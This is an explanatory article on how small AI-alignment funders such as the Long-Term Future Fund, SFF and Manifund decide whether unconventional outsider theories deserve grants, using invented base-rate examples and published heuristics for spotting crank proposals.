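# Telling promising unconventional alignment theories from crank proposals

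## What small funders of alignment research face

Alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Companies, universities and charities employ people to work on it, while others work alone, some on grants of a few thousand to a few hundred thousand dollars. The small funds that make these grants have few staff, and many take applications from anyone. Some applicants are strangers who claim their theory solves the whole problem. The fund managers who evaluate applications and recommend grants must decide quickly whether such a theory deserves money, a careful reading or a refusal. Funding a worthless theory wastes money that could have gone to better work, but refusing a stranger who is right could do far more harm, and the fund might never learn of it.

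In much alignment work, researchers run experiments in which they train or probe a model and measure what it does. Researchers doing conceptual alignment work don't experiment on AI systems. They might instead define what it means for a machine to have a goal, argue that some training method would reward deception, or prove a theorem about an idealised reasoner.

Unconventional alignment theories are hard to check. No current experiment can settle an argument about systems more capable than any yet built, although some of these arguments become testable as systems improve. Verifying a theorem's proof can also leave the important question open, because the dispute is usually over whether the theorem's assumptions describe any real machine. This difficulty came up in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Linch, calebp and colleagues, 2023), a public question session with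 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a small funder that worked mostly on AI risk. A commenter, Wei Dai, asked about proposals in metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophy makes progress. Linchuan Zhang (Linch), a fund manager, replied that he was "confused about how it's possible to know" whether someone was getting anywhere in it. Dai answered that evaluators can use their own philosophical judgement or defer to someone else's. Metaphilosophy is an extreme case, but much conceptual alignment research is almost as hard to check.

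An outsider is an applicant without training, a post or a reputation in the field. A grand theory is a proposal that claims to solve the whole alignment problem or show that it is not a real problem, often using the author's own new framework. A crank is a person who holds to an unsound theory whatever objections others raise, so calling someone a crank criticises their conduct as well as their theory.

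Hurried readers tend to confuse being wrong, being unconventional and being unresponsive to correction. Plenty of respectable research is wrong, and an author who finds the error and withdraws the claim has behaved as a scientist should. Unconventional work merely differs from what the field normally does. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), the results post of a blog with its own grants programme, includes $5,000 for generating several thousand novels in which AI behaves well, in case models trained on them behave likewise. The blog's author had thought he was joking when he first raised the idea. The proposal is odd, but nothing about it suggests a crank. Unresponsiveness is a trait of the author, and it shows only over time. A funder can hardly detect it from a single application, read once before anyone has raised an objection.

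### One fund's workload

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) has made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million, according to EA Funds, the grantmaking programme that housed it. Linch and colleagues reported that between January 2022 and April 2023, LTFF evaluated over 1,000 applications and recommended about $13 million across more than 300 grants, with a median response time of 29 days. The average grant was roughly $43,000, and about three in ten applications succeeded. That success rate includes requests of every kind, such as money for training and events, and is a poor guide to a grand theory's chances of being funded.

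Oliver Habryka, one of the managers, estimated that the equivalent of about 1.5 full-time staff handled some 250 grants a year. At 1,800 working hours a year, a staff of that size had 3,600 hours in those sixteen months, or about three and a half hours per application. This estimate is crude because Habryka gave his staffing figure in September 2023 and it may not hold for the whole period, and because the staff also had to handle correspondence and run the fund in those hours. He guessed that one team at Open Philanthropy, a much larger foundation now called Coefficient Giving, made 350 to 450 grants a year with seven or eight full-time staff, or about a third as many grants per person.

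The managers gave different accounts of how many people read an application. Habryka wrote that a single manager evaluated the vast majority of grants, and the chair then did a sanity check. Zhang wrote on the same day that there were two or three evaluators. They may have been describing the same practice, with only Zhang counting the chair. Daniel Eth, another manager, added that more people looked at applications that were near the funding line or had more at stake than at those that seemed an obvious yes or no. Presumably, most grand theories from unknown authors look like an obvious no and only one person reads them before they are rejected.

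The fund's managers rarely discussed grants with each other, so they had little chance to correct that reader's mistakes. Habryka said the volume of requests had left them hardly any time to do so. Zhang quoted Asya Bergal, then the fund's chair, as saying it had changed from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". In a discussion of grant recommendations from the Long-Term Future Fund (2023), a manager guessed that his colleagues did explicit back-of-the-envelope calculations for only 5 to 20 per cent of grants.

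A lack of discussion matters most for proposals that divide opinion. Zhang recalled some disagreements in which one manager championed a project, believing it could save the world, while others thought it useless for that purpose. If the only manager who reads such an application is not one who would champion it, the managers never debate its merits.

Neither LTFF's totals nor Astral Codex Ten's separate grand theories from other requests. The figures therefore don't show how many of LTFF's thousand or so applications were grand theories, or the base rate, meaning the share of such applications that are valuable. Caleb Parikh, the head of EA Funds in 2023 (the "calebp" of the question session), provided some indirect evidence by looking at how some 200 applicants had heard of LTFF. About half or more had come through the effective altruism community, the charitable movement to which the fund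 belonged, and fewer than 5 per cent through online searches. LTFF therefore probably received fewer applications from complete strangers than an open prize contest would.

### Who reads AI proposals in 2025 and 2026

LTFF announced its closure in the summer of 2026. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, its departing lead gave several reasons: other funders had arrived, the managers had work that seemed more valuable, and the grants he was most excited about, including grants to individuals, were often legally awkward for the parent charity. He also defended the fund's reliance on part-time managers, who spent most of their week on research, policy or running organisations. Full-time grantmakers, he argued, rarely have deep knowledge of an area without many years of experience, and so struggle to "build conviction in highly promising but overlooked or 'low status'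 ideas", a description that fits a good outsider's theory when it first arrives.

EA Funds has reversed this arrangement in the successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The fund has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and Parikh as an adviser, and is hiring a programme officer who will spend more than 80 per cent of the job on grantmaking. That small team does most of the reading of AI proposals. Anyone may apply at any time, and grants will typically stay below $150,000. EA Funds has promised quarterly reports on what it funds and why, the first before the end of 2026.

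Some LTFF managers plan to keep working part-time through the AI Risk Mitigation Fund. Under the procedure in *Our grantmaking process*, a lead reader writes an assessment of each application and scores it from −5 to +5. Other managers may then read the application and the assessment and add their own scores. The fund approves the grant if the average passes a threshold of about 2.5 to 3. Averaging makes it hard for a proposal with only one strong supporter to pass. If the lead reader gives it a 5 and two colleagues each give it a 0, the average is 1.7, well below the threshold.

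Most of LTFF's live applications have gone, with the applicants' permission, to a platform that Habryka launched in 2026. According to his announcement, *Lightcone Commons*, it also took in live applications from two other funding sites. Each evaluator submits an order in which to fund projects, and funders choose which evaluators to follow and how closely. No evaluator can veto another's recommendation, but no one has to look through all the applications, so one that looks unpromising may go unread. The first round closed to applicants on 22 August 2026, with recommendations due by 22 October. Habryka and LTFF's departing lead are taking part, as is the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, according to his *Introducing Lightcone Commons*. Another participant admits in *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* to preferring to fund people already "doing good things in the wild" over people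 with good applications, which puts an outsider who has only a document to show at a disadvantage.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose money comes largely from the investor Jaan Tallinn, is larger and expects to distribute $20 million to $40 million across its 2026 rounds. An application normally has to win a Speculation Grant before it can enter a round. Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses the people who approve these grants, some of whom stay anonymous. Over 95 per cent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had won a Speculation Grant, though a later evaluator can occasionally add one that did not. Twelve evaluators, called Recommenders, then evaluate the applications, with six on the main track and three each on the freedom and fairness tracks. All of them can evaluate any eligible application, and SFF has no separate panel for AI. SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations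 Announcement* (2025) named nine of the previous year's twelve, including Mowshowitz, Nate Soares and Atoosa Kasirzadeh. According to commenters on *Lightcone Commons* with apparent inside knowledge of SFF, Recommenders must skim every application in the round but need not evaluate each one.

SFF also cannot recommend money for an individual without a fiscal sponsor, an organisation with charity status that hosts the project. Someone with a grand theory and no institution therefore has to persuade a charity to host the project before SFF's readers will consider the theory.

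Manifund, a charity that runs an online funding platform, spreads the decision much more widely. It gives budgets to individual experts in AI safety, known as regrantors. They recommend grants on their own judgement, and Manifund reviews the recommendations and pays. Regrantors active in 2025 included Richard Ngo, Ryan Kidd and Gavin Leech, and Manifund publishes their grants and comments. Historically anyone could post a proposal, as Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* explains, but the charity now wants to seek out more applicants itself, possibly using language models. *Regranting in 2026* (2026) argues for expansion on the grounds that finding talented people and giving them budgets is easier than enlarging a professionally staffed foundation. Manifund listed the regrantors it hoped to fund in 2026, with $50,000 each, but the plan depended on raising $2 million.

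Regranting is attractive for unusual proposals because one supporter with a budget can fund them without persuading a committee. Regrantors still consider each other's decisions. After Evan Hubinger funded the first proposal from Timaeus, a research group, two more regrantors added money based on his endorsement.

Astral Codex Ten received 654 applications across all subjects in its 2025 round and funded 42, about 6 per cent. Volunteer experts read the shortlisted proposals, with Habryka, Sydney von Arx and Jake Mendel reading those on AI. In an earlier round, the blog's author passed every AI application to LTFF, according to a passage reproduced on the archive page *Long-Term Future Fund*.

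Habryka has read AI proposals for LTFF and Astral Codex Ten and now does so on his own platform, while Mowshowitz has evaluated proposals for both SFF and Lightcone Commons. An outsider who applies to four funders may therefore not get four independent evaluations. SFF reduces the problem by changing its Recommenders from round to round, and tells applicants that new Recommenders may take a different view.

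### Why applications fail, and how little applicants hear

Asked for the commonest grounds for rejection, one LTFF manager set aside the obvious misfits and said that most of the remaining projects would not be valuable enough for the long-term future even if they went well. Less often, the evidence that the applicant could carry out the project was too weak. The manager's examples were mostly ordinary ones: a question that did not seem important, a method unlikely to answer it, a real bottleneck that lay elsewhere, poor earlier research on a similar topic. In Linch and colleagues, Zhang added that he worries when applicants in a well-trodden area do not know the earlier work, and also when they know it but cannot explain how theirs differs or improves on it. (He made an exception for people who say openly that they only want to add more hours to a neglected question.)

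None of this excludes people just for being outsiders. *Our grantmaking process* says that fund managers look for a track record but are "very open" to people new to AI safety who show other signs that they may do great work. But an outsider who does only theory has few obvious ways to show such signs.

Funders turn down many proposals for reasons other than the quality of the idea. Astral Codex Ten turned down some proposals that its author considered great, either because the evaluators could not examine them in enough depth to feel comfortable, or because of conflicts of interest or a lack of money. A long, grand theory written in its author's own vocabulary is especially likely to be rejected for the first reason. Reading one properly can take longer than the three and a half hours that LTFF had for an average application, and anyone can now use a language model to produce such a text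 quickly and fluently.

Applicants seldom learn which of these reasons applied to them. Zhang conceded that LTFF rarely gave feedback to the people it rejected and gave only limited feedback to those it funded. He did not explain why, but the shortage of staff time is an obvious possible reason. When someone asked the managers to name past grants they disagreed with, Parikh said that criticising particular applications in public could look like "punching down" and make applying riskier than people had expected. This concern would not apply to private feedback. SFF asks its Recommenders to give the organisations they evaluate some positive or negative feedback, according to the commenters under *Lightcone Commons*.

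Zhang told rejected applicants in general that the fund's managers had very likely made mistakes, and that anyone still excited about a project should consider continuing without LTFF's money. Both an outsider with a sound theory and a crank could act on that advice. Because neither receives a specific objection to answer, the fund doesn't see how they respond to criticism.

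## How rare successes and unequal costs shape the decision

A fund manager who screens grand theories can mistakenly let through a worthless one (a false pass) or turn down a valuable one (a false rejection). Stricter screening reduces false passes but increases false rejections. How strict a fund should be depends on how rare valuable theories are and how much harm each mistake does.

Suppose a fund receives 200 grand theories and 2 of them are valuable, a base rate of 1 per cent. The manager reads each one briefly for signs of quality, and this test passes 80 per cent of the valuable theories and 10 per cent of the rest. On average, 1.6 valuable theories and 19.8 of the 198 worthless ones pass, so a theory that passes has a 1.6 in 21.4 chance of being valuable, or 7.5 per cent. More than nine in ten theories that pass are worthless, even though the test rejects most worthless theories,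 because so few of the theories submitted are valuable.

If a second reader applies a test with the same rates, and the two readers' mistakes are independent, 1.28 valuable theories and 1.98 worthless ones pass both. The chance that a theory passing both tests is valuable rises to 39 per cent, but the fund now rejects 36 per cent of the valuable theories instead of 20 per cent.

In practice, a second reader helps less than this because readers tend to make the same mistakes. Two managers who admire careful notation, or who consult the same expert, will often let through the same worthless theories. Suppose a worthless theory that fooled the first reader has an even chance of fooling the second, and a valuable one that passed the first has a 90 per cent chance of passing again. The chance that a theory passing both readers is valuable then rises only to 13 per cent. Screening by software has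 the same weakness. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, cites an evaluation of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time.

A fund can also use two tests leniently, passing any theory that succeeds on at least one.

| Rule in the invented example | Valuable theories passed (of 2) | Worthless theories passed (of 198) | Chance that a passing theory is valuable |
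|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 1.6 | 19.8 | 7.5% |
| Both of two independent tests | 1.28 | 1.98 | 39% |
| Both of two correlated tests | 1.44 | 9.9 | 13% |
| Either of two independent tests | 1.92 | 37.6 | 4.9% |

### How likely a theory must be to succeed

Whether 7.5 per cent is good enough depends on the stakes. Call the value of a success V, the harm from funding a worthless theory D, and the cost of the grant c. If a theory has probability p of being valuable, the expected gain from funding it is pV − (1 − p)D − c. This is positive when

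p > (c + D) / (V + D).

With a grant of $50,000, harm of $10,000 and a success worth $2 million, the threshold is $60,000 divided by $2,010,000, or about 3 per cent. The fund should therefore pay for every theory that passes the single test, even though it expects more than nine in ten to fail.

The cost c should include the good the money could have done elsewhere. In *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, addresses this problem by asking where a funder should set the bar for a grant it has already investigated. If the best alternative use of the $50,000 would produce $100,000 worth of good, c is $100,000 and the threshold rises to 5.5 per cent.

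The formula's result depends on numbers that, for grand theories, a manager can only guess. If a success is worth $20 million, the threshold falls to 0.3 per cent, which is below the base rate, so by the formula the fund should pay for all 200 theories without reading them. Anyone who assumes a large enough V can justify almost any grant. The result is just as sensitive to the base rate, which no funder has published. If fewer than about 1 theory in 260 is valuable, a theory that passes the single test no longer has a 3 per cent chance of being valuable.

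### When worthless theories become easier to write

Suppose that applicants write with language models, and that fluent text raises the false-pass rate from 10 to 40 per cent. The manager still recognises 80 per cent of the valuable theories, but 79.2 worthless ones now pass too. The chance that a passing theory is valuable drops to 2 per cent, which is below the threshold, so the fund should stop making grants based on this test. The same is true at any false-pass rate above about 26 per cent.

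The 40 per cent is invented, but some evidence supports the direction of the change. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints posted between 2018 and June 2024, using statistical traces in the abstracts to identify those probably written with a model's help. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue among papers without these traces, but a lower chance among papers with them. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.

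A reader who used to treat sophisticated prose as a weak sign of quality would therefore do worse by relying on it now. The study is correlational, and it measured merit by reviewers' acceptance, which is a poor measure for unconventional work. It also covered people who post preprints, many of them professional researchers, and models much weaker than today's. We can't tell from it how often a manager would pass a worthless alignment theory.

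Making papers easier to write can also reverse the decision by increasing the number of submissions, even if readers stay as discerning as they were. With the original 10 per cent false-pass rate, the chance that a theory that passes is valuable falls below 3 per cent once the fund receives more than 520 worthless theories for every 2 valuable ones. Kusumegi and colleagues found that researchers who took up language models then posted 24 to 89 per cent more papers, depending on the field and the author's background. An increase of that size would not by itself reverse the decision in the example, but the study didn't count people who had never written a paper and now can.

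### The evaluator's hours

The example has so far ignored the cost of reading. Reading 200 theories takes 700 hours at three and a half hours each, which is roughly LTFF's average for an application. At $100 an hour, this costs $70,000. That is small compared with the $1.9 million that the fund, in the original version of the example, can expect to gain from funding the theories that pass.

However, counting only wages understates the burden of review, because few people can judge this work and a fund can't quickly hire more of them. If an expert spends 40 hours carefully reading each theory that passes, the reading takes about 860 hours in the original example. When the false-pass rate rises to 40 per cent, it takes about 3,200 hours, nearly as much time as LTFF's whole staff had in sixteen months.

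Kuhle builds a formal model of this shortage. Readers can ignore a paper, check it, or trust it without checking. An author's reputation is the probability that their work is correct. Checking beats ignoring only when that probability multiplied by V exceeds the cost of checking, and it beats trusting only when the expected damage from an error exceeds that cost. Readers therefore ignore authors with low reputations, check those in the middle, and trust those at the top. As papers become easier to write and compete for the same attention, the reputation needed to get checked rises and the reputation needed to be trusted falls. In the limit, readers check almost nothing and use a paper only if its author's reputation is above D/(V + D), which is the funding threshold with the grant cost set to zero.

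An outsider with a sound theory does badly under these conditions because no one reads far enough to find out that it is sound. In Kuhle's model, AI could reverse this by reducing the work of checking faster than it reduces the work of writing. That may happen for formal proofs, but it is harder to see how it would happen soon for judging whether a theorem's assumptions describe any real machine.

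Another response is to make the first sort quicker. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) proposes that scientific peers rank short summaries before anyone writes a full review. In its simulations, the process still accepts about 86 per cent of papers ranked between the top 3 and the top 10 per cent, even when a judgement from a summary is three times as noisy as a full review. But twenty people sort each paper, so their mistakes can partly cancel out. A small fund that has only one person quickly read a grand theory gets a noisy judgement with no others to average it against.

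### What a small first grant buys

A fund that can't tell from a document whether a theory is valuable can pay to find out more. Take the version of the example with fluent AI text, in which 80.8 theories pass and their chance of being valuable is only 2 per cent. The fund gives each applicant $5,000 to reach an agreed result within three months, and pays the remaining $45,000 only to those who reach it. If 80 per cent of the valuable theories and 20 per cent of the worthless ones get there, 1.28 valuable and 15.8 worthless remain, and the chance is back to 7.5 per cent. The fund comes out about $1.2 million ahead, whereas paying every passing applicant in full would have lost it about $1.6 million. (This assumes that a $5,000 grant to a worthless theory does no harm beyond its cost.)

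The gain depends almost entirely on which result the applicant has to deliver. If it is only another essay, a worthless theory can get through the second stage as easily as it got through the first. If 60 per cent of the worthless theories succeed, the chance after the first grant is 2.6 per cent, and the fund has spent $404,000 and still has no good reason to pay for the second stage. A good theory that needs two years to yield anything will also fail a three-month test.

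Funders learn from earlier grants. Linch (2023), in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, described anonymised applications that LTFF or a similar funder had rejected. Some came from people LTFF had funded before, whose results the managers thought mediocre. He guessed that this was the most common reason for rejection on his list. Another applicant had produced no results from an earlier grant, not even negative ones, and hadn't explained why.

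### Reasons to tolerate many failures

The best-known defence of funding long shots is Karnofsky's 2016 argument for hits-based giving. He argued that a few enormous successes may account for most of what philanthropy achieves, so a funder should be willing to make grants that are more than 90 per cent likely to fail if a success would be big enough. His examples included the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the agricultural research behind the Green Revolution and Katharine McCormick's funding of early work on the contraceptive pill. He thought a funder looking for such successes shouldn't insist on strong evidence or defer to expert opinion, because the best opportunities would often look weak by those standards.

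The historical examples show that hits exist, but not how many failures a funder pays for before finding one. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* proposed a study to find out and offered $1,500 to anyone who would carry it out.

Hits-based giving also depends on expert knowledge. Karnofsky wanted decisions to rest on the excitement of trusted people with world-class knowledge of the area, who could explain the objections to an idea as well as its promise. He warned that a funder with only a superficial understanding would end up with projects that others had passed over for good reasons. A manager who has three and a half hours to assess an unfamiliar theory is in that position, and can't use hits-based giving to justify taking a chance on it.

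Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, made a related argument about people in *Rule Thinkers In, Not Out* (2019). He imagined a box that produces scientific hypotheses, half of them false and the other half true and as important as relativity. The box would be the most valuable object in the world, and he guessed that it still would be if only 1 per cent of its hypotheses were true. He argued that original thinkers are like the box, so one brilliant idea should be enough to make someone worth reading and a foolish one shouldn't disqualify them, just as Isaac Newton's work on Bible codes did not make his physics any worse.

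The argument assumes that ideas are easy to test. Alexander wrote that obviously false ideas do little harm because a reader can discard them. But fluent writing makes false ideas harder to spot, and many alignment theories have no quick test. Alexander also conceded that ninety-nine bad ideas should make a reader more suspicious of the hundredth. Most outsiders who apply to a fund lack the one proven good idea that would rule them in.

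A commenter on the essay objected that communities need to vet thinkers as well as collect hypotheses, since members build on what people in good standing agree about, and that a persuasive but unreliable person can mislead others for years. The commenter later revised parts of this view. Alexander mostly agreed with the objection, replying that he had been thinking of books and that people's defences are weaker in person. Giving a grant is closer to the commenter's case than to reading a book, because other people may take the grant as a sign that someone has vetted the theory.

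Alexander credited the idea of ruling people in to Alyssa Vance's post *negative and positive selection*. Negative selection rejects anyone who fails any one of many tests, while positive selection looks for outstanding performance on a single test. Vance objects that under negative selection the failure rates of all the tests add up. In the invented example, a fund that required a theory to pass ten independent tests, each passing 80 per cent of the valuable theories, would keep only 11 per cent of them.

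Positive selection corresponds roughly to the lenient rule in the table, under which a theory needs to pass only one of two tests. Theories that pass exactly one have a 1.8 per cent chance of being valuable. If a success is worth $2 million, this is below the 3 per cent threshold, so the fund does better by requiring both. Once a success is worth more than about $3.4 million, the lenient rule is better. Two people who agree about every theory's chances can therefore disagree about which rule to use if one thinks a success is worth twice as much as the other does. The lenient rule also costs about $2 million in grants, compared with $163,000 for the strict one, and a small fund may not have the money.

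### Reasons to be strict

One argument for strictness is that D may be larger than it looks. When a commenter said LTFF should fund anyone above a certain level of talent, one of its managers replied that much of a grant's effect is on the surrounding field. Weak work dilutes a field and attracts more weak work. Able newcomers read it, decide that the people involved are amateurs, and go elsewhere. The manager's example was cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later, which has attracted little scientific attention or money.

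The commenter thought people would forget most weak work, and a fund should back many perspectives and let people judge them through discussion. The manager conceded that most weak work would not damage a field as badly as in the cryonics case, but still expected it to affect who joined the field.

In the invented example, the fund should refuse theories that pass the single test only if each worthless grant does more than about $108,000 of harm, which is more than twice the size of the grant. A published theory that carries a respected fund's name and embarrasses serious researchers might do that much damage, but a private grant for six months of reading and writing probably wouldn't. Neither side of the exchange offered a measurement. The manager's case rested on AI safety being a very new field, so it should weaken as the field gets older.

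Adverse selection is another reason for a funder to be careful. The proposals that reach a funder may be unusually bad because better-informed funders have already declined them for reasons that outsiders can't see. Linch gave several examples. One academic claimed to be opening a new line of research, but a scientist in a neighbouring field said the work was routine there. Another application had endorsements and fashionable terms, but the managers couldn't tell the work apart from ordinary research on making AI more capable. Some donors had funded projects because they were confident that LTFF would also fund them, but more slowly, when LTFF had already rejected several of them.

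LTFF did not publish such reasons, some of which were confidential, so the next funder sees only an attractive proposal that still needs money. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* describes a closely related effect called the winner's curse. If a funder rates a project more highly than other funders do, that is evidence that the funder has overrated it.

How much another funder's refusal should lower the estimate depends on the reason for it. In the invented example, a theory that passes one fund's test after failing an equally good, independent test elsewhere has a 1.8 per cent chance of being valuable, which is too low to fund. But if the other fund turns away half of all theories unjudged, for lack of money or expertise, and tests the rest, its refusal lowers the chance only from 7.5 to 4.9 per cent, which still justifies a grant. Astral Codex Ten has turned down proposals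 that its author considered great, so a refusal with no reason given is weak evidence. An outsider who has applied nowhere else has no refusals to explain, and Linch limited his warning to projects that a funder hears of through the community's normal channels.

Austin Chen of Manifund replied to Linch that funding this kind of work resembles early investment in start-ups, where missing the one great success matters far more than backing ninety-nine failures. If 100 projects include one worth +1,000, four worth −100 and the rest worth nothing, funding them all yields +600. If they instead include two worth +1,000 and three worth −1,000, the total is −1,000, and careful filtering starts to matter. Chen believed that the best projects were much better than the worst were bad. Jeff Kaufman pointed out that an investor can lose only the investment, while a grantmaker may fund work that does harm,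 such as combative outreach or the mishandling of dangerous information. A theorist who only writes papers seems less likely to do that kind of harm than someone who speaks for the field in public.

### When more funders help

If several funders judge a proposal independently, one may support a valuable theory that another overlooks. With the rates in the example, a single funder rejects 20 per cent of valuable theories. The share that every funder rejects falls to 4 per cent with two funders and 0.8 per cent with three.

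Adding funders also gets more worthless theories funded, because they too need only one supporter. With five funders, nearly every valuable theory gets a grant, but so do 81 of the 198 worthless ones, and the chance that a funded theory is valuable falls to 2.4 per cent. Most of the benefit comes from the second and third funders, and later ones mainly add grants to worthless theories. Whether the second funder is worth adding depends on V, because theories that only one of two funders supports have a 1.8 per cent chance of being valuable.

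The result is worse if the funders share a blind spot. Suppose all five overlook the same 20 per cent of valuable theories, perhaps because they have similar training and dislike the same vocabulary, while each is fooled by different worthless ones. Adding funders then doesn't help the overlooked theories, but it does make it more likely that a worthless theory will be funded by whoever is most inclined to believe it, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Funders that use the same reviewers, as some alignment funders do, are likely to share blind spots.

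Funders can talk to each other to avoid paying for what someone else sensibly rejected, but the more they defer to each other, the less independent their judgements become. Linch acknowledged that well-coordinated funders may be more likely to make the same mistakes. Under his post, he suggested that funders tell each other what they know about an applicant's integrity, what they thought of private work the others can't see, and what an expert said about a field the others don't know. He suggested they not share the mere fact that a proposal fell below their bar, or their opinion of published work that the others are competent to judge.

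Another commenter, Michael Dickens, suggested deferring more when most evaluators investigate for themselves, and investigating more when most defer. The donors who paid because they assumed LTFF would approve had deferred to a judgement they never checked.

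## Rules used by people who have read many failed theories

The invented example assumed that a brief reading passes 80 per cent of valuable theories and 10 per cent of worthless ones. Nobody has measured those rates for real readers of grand theories. Fund managers instead have advice from mathematicians, physicists and alignment researchers who have read many failed theories and noticed what the failures had in common.

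Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, wrote some of the best-known advice, *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong*, in January 2008, when people kept asking him about a preprint that claimed to solve a famous problem. He hadn't read it, and said that reading all such papers would leave him no time for anything else. He asked how to decide "in ten minutes or less" whether such a paper is worth reading. He admitted that an author's reputation affects the decision but saw a danger of elitism in relying on it, so his ten signs concern only the text.

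Most such rules are about an author's knowledge of earlier work, willingness to make claims that could turn out false, mathematical literacy, or response to criticism.

### Knowledge of earlier work

A well-informed author can name the nearest previous attempts, explain why they fell short, and say what the new theory does differently. In Linch and colleagues, Linchuan Zhang expected this of LTFF applicants in well-trodden areas such as adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them), which people inside and outside the effective altruism community have studied at length.

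Aaronson counts it against a paper if it doesn't build on previous work, because mathematics is cumulative. Even Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's last theorem, and Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture, relied on other people's results. Aaronson later added that a paper is also suspect if it never discusses the barriers that earlier attempts ran into. This second sign is probably more useful to a fund manager, because an author can cite fifty papers without understanding why the problem is still open, and someone who doesn't know why earlier attempts failed will probably fail for the same reason.

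Newcomers to alignment seem to keep proposing the same few ideas. In *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth guessed that about 75 per cent of newcomers from machine learning first suggest some version of training one AI to help align another. People who know less of the standard arguments suggest training on human feedback, or fixing problems as they appear until none remain. Those who like theory tend to reinvent inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want from what they do. Wentworth had started with a variant of that idea himself. He thought most newcomers took about five years to get from their first idea to plausibly useful work, but he called all these impressions subjective and tentative.

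Wentworth was answering people who wanted to fund almost everyone, on the grounds that a few successes would make up for the failures. That argument holds only if the projects succeed or fail independently. Suppose each idea has a 1 per cent chance of working. A fund that backs 100 people with 100 different ideas has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. If 75 of those people share one idea, and it works for all of them or for none, the fund has backed only 26 ideas and its chance falls to 23 per cent.

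Several researchers disagreed in the comments. Evan Hubinger said the common first ideas were reasonable directions, but each was a whole research topic and not yet a plan for solving alignment. Quintin Pope thought alignment researchers dismissed ideas too quickly, and often for the wrong reasons. Radford Neal pointed out that the standard objection to an old idea may be mistaken, in which case the field needs a newcomer who works on the idea long enough to notice. Wentworth replied to Pope that nobody in such a young field can prove an idea will fail, so most people should drop ideas that look unlikely to work and leave them to one or two others.

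Authors can now easily fake knowledge of earlier work, because a language model can write a competent literature review for someone who has read none of the literature. A reader can check by looking up the passages the theory depends on in two or three of the cited works. Greg Bernhardt's scoring system, published on the discussion site Physics Forums, gives 30 penalty points for citing sources that refute the author's position.

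Some outsiders with sound ideas would fail this test because they come from another field and describe a known problem in unfamiliar words. Others may try too hard to look well read. Aaronson distrusts papers that spend pages on standard material, since an author who had settled a famous question wouldn't need to define its basic terms for experts. Publishing habits also differ between fields. Bernhardt gives 20 points for linking to a paper on a personal website, but that would be a poor guide in alignment, where Wentworth and many others publish on blogs and forums.

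### Claims that could turn out false

The physicist Jeremy Bernstein argued in his essay "How Can We Be Sure That Albert Einstein Was Not a Crank?", collected in *Cranks, Quarks, and the Cosmos* (1993), that a sound theory connects with what physicists already know and makes new predictions precise enough to check. He said he had never seen a crank's theory in physics that offered a new quantitative prediction anyone could verify or refute. Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity may have looked bizarre at first, but it was full of predictions.

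Relativity also shows what it means to connect with known results. It gives the kinetic energy of a body of mass m moving at speed v as

(γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

and c is the speed of light. When v is small compared with c, this is almost exactly the ½mv² of Newton's mechanics. At 300 kilometres a second, faster than any spacecraft has flown, the two formulas differ by less than one part in a million. Einstein's theory therefore kept the successes of the one it replaced. As Universe Today's *Why Einstein Will Never Be Wrong* explains, anyone who now wants to replace Einstein must either bring experimental evidence against general relativity or show that a new theory passes the same tests, for instance by containing his as an approximation.

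Sean Carroll, another physicist, has a quick version of this test for new theories of the universe. He asks what ratio of hydrogen to helium the theory predicts for the early universe, and then how much deuterium and lithium. The standard theory explains these amounts very well, so he sees little reason to take a rival seriously until it can do the same.

In an online discussion of alignment proposals, one participant suggested drawing up a similar list of questions for every new theory. The examples were treacherous turns, in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough to stop obeying, and self-correction in situations unlike those in training. A fund could add other problems that alignment researchers already debate, such as whether the theory still works if the system seeks power as a means to its other goals, or after the system has redesigned itself.

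These questions are harder to mark than Carroll's. Astronomers can measure helium, but a fund manager has to judge whether a proposed solution to treacherous turns would work. A language model can also supply the expected answers, and a fixed list would reject a theory that solves one problem well and ignores the rest. Another participant objected that half-baked suggestions are valuable in a field where nobody has built even half of a safe AI.

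An author's answers may still show how they reason. Wentworth said newcomers often respond to a failure case by arguing that it is unlikely. He wants them to ask what else could go wrong in the same way, because new technology always brings surprises and a strategy that can't survive them will fail.

An experiment can succeed and still provide almost no support for a theory. Scientific American's *In Physics, Telling Cranks from Experts Ain't Easy* describes an outsider who built a smoke-ring machine from three rubbish bins, rubber sheets and a disco smoke machine to provide evidence for his own theory of physics. The machine worked, but ordinary physics also predicts smoke rings. Suppose a reader gives a theory a 1 per cent chance of being true, and an experiment a 95 per cent chance of succeeding whether the theory is true or not. After a success, the theory's chance of being true is still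 1 per cent. If the experiment had only a 5 per cent chance of succeeding when the theory is false, a success would raise that figure to 16 per cent. A manager should therefore ask what result the theory's critics expect.

Much conceptual work makes no measurable predictions, but its author can still risk being wrong, for example by proving a theorem. Others can then check the proof and argue about whether its assumptions fit real machines. In Conjecture's *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, Adam Shimi wondered whether the assumptions behind one set of theorems about power-seeking matched how real systems get their goals, but he thought the theorems had brought out subtle points. Someone who believes alignment is impossible could also state exactly what no method can achieve and try to prove it.

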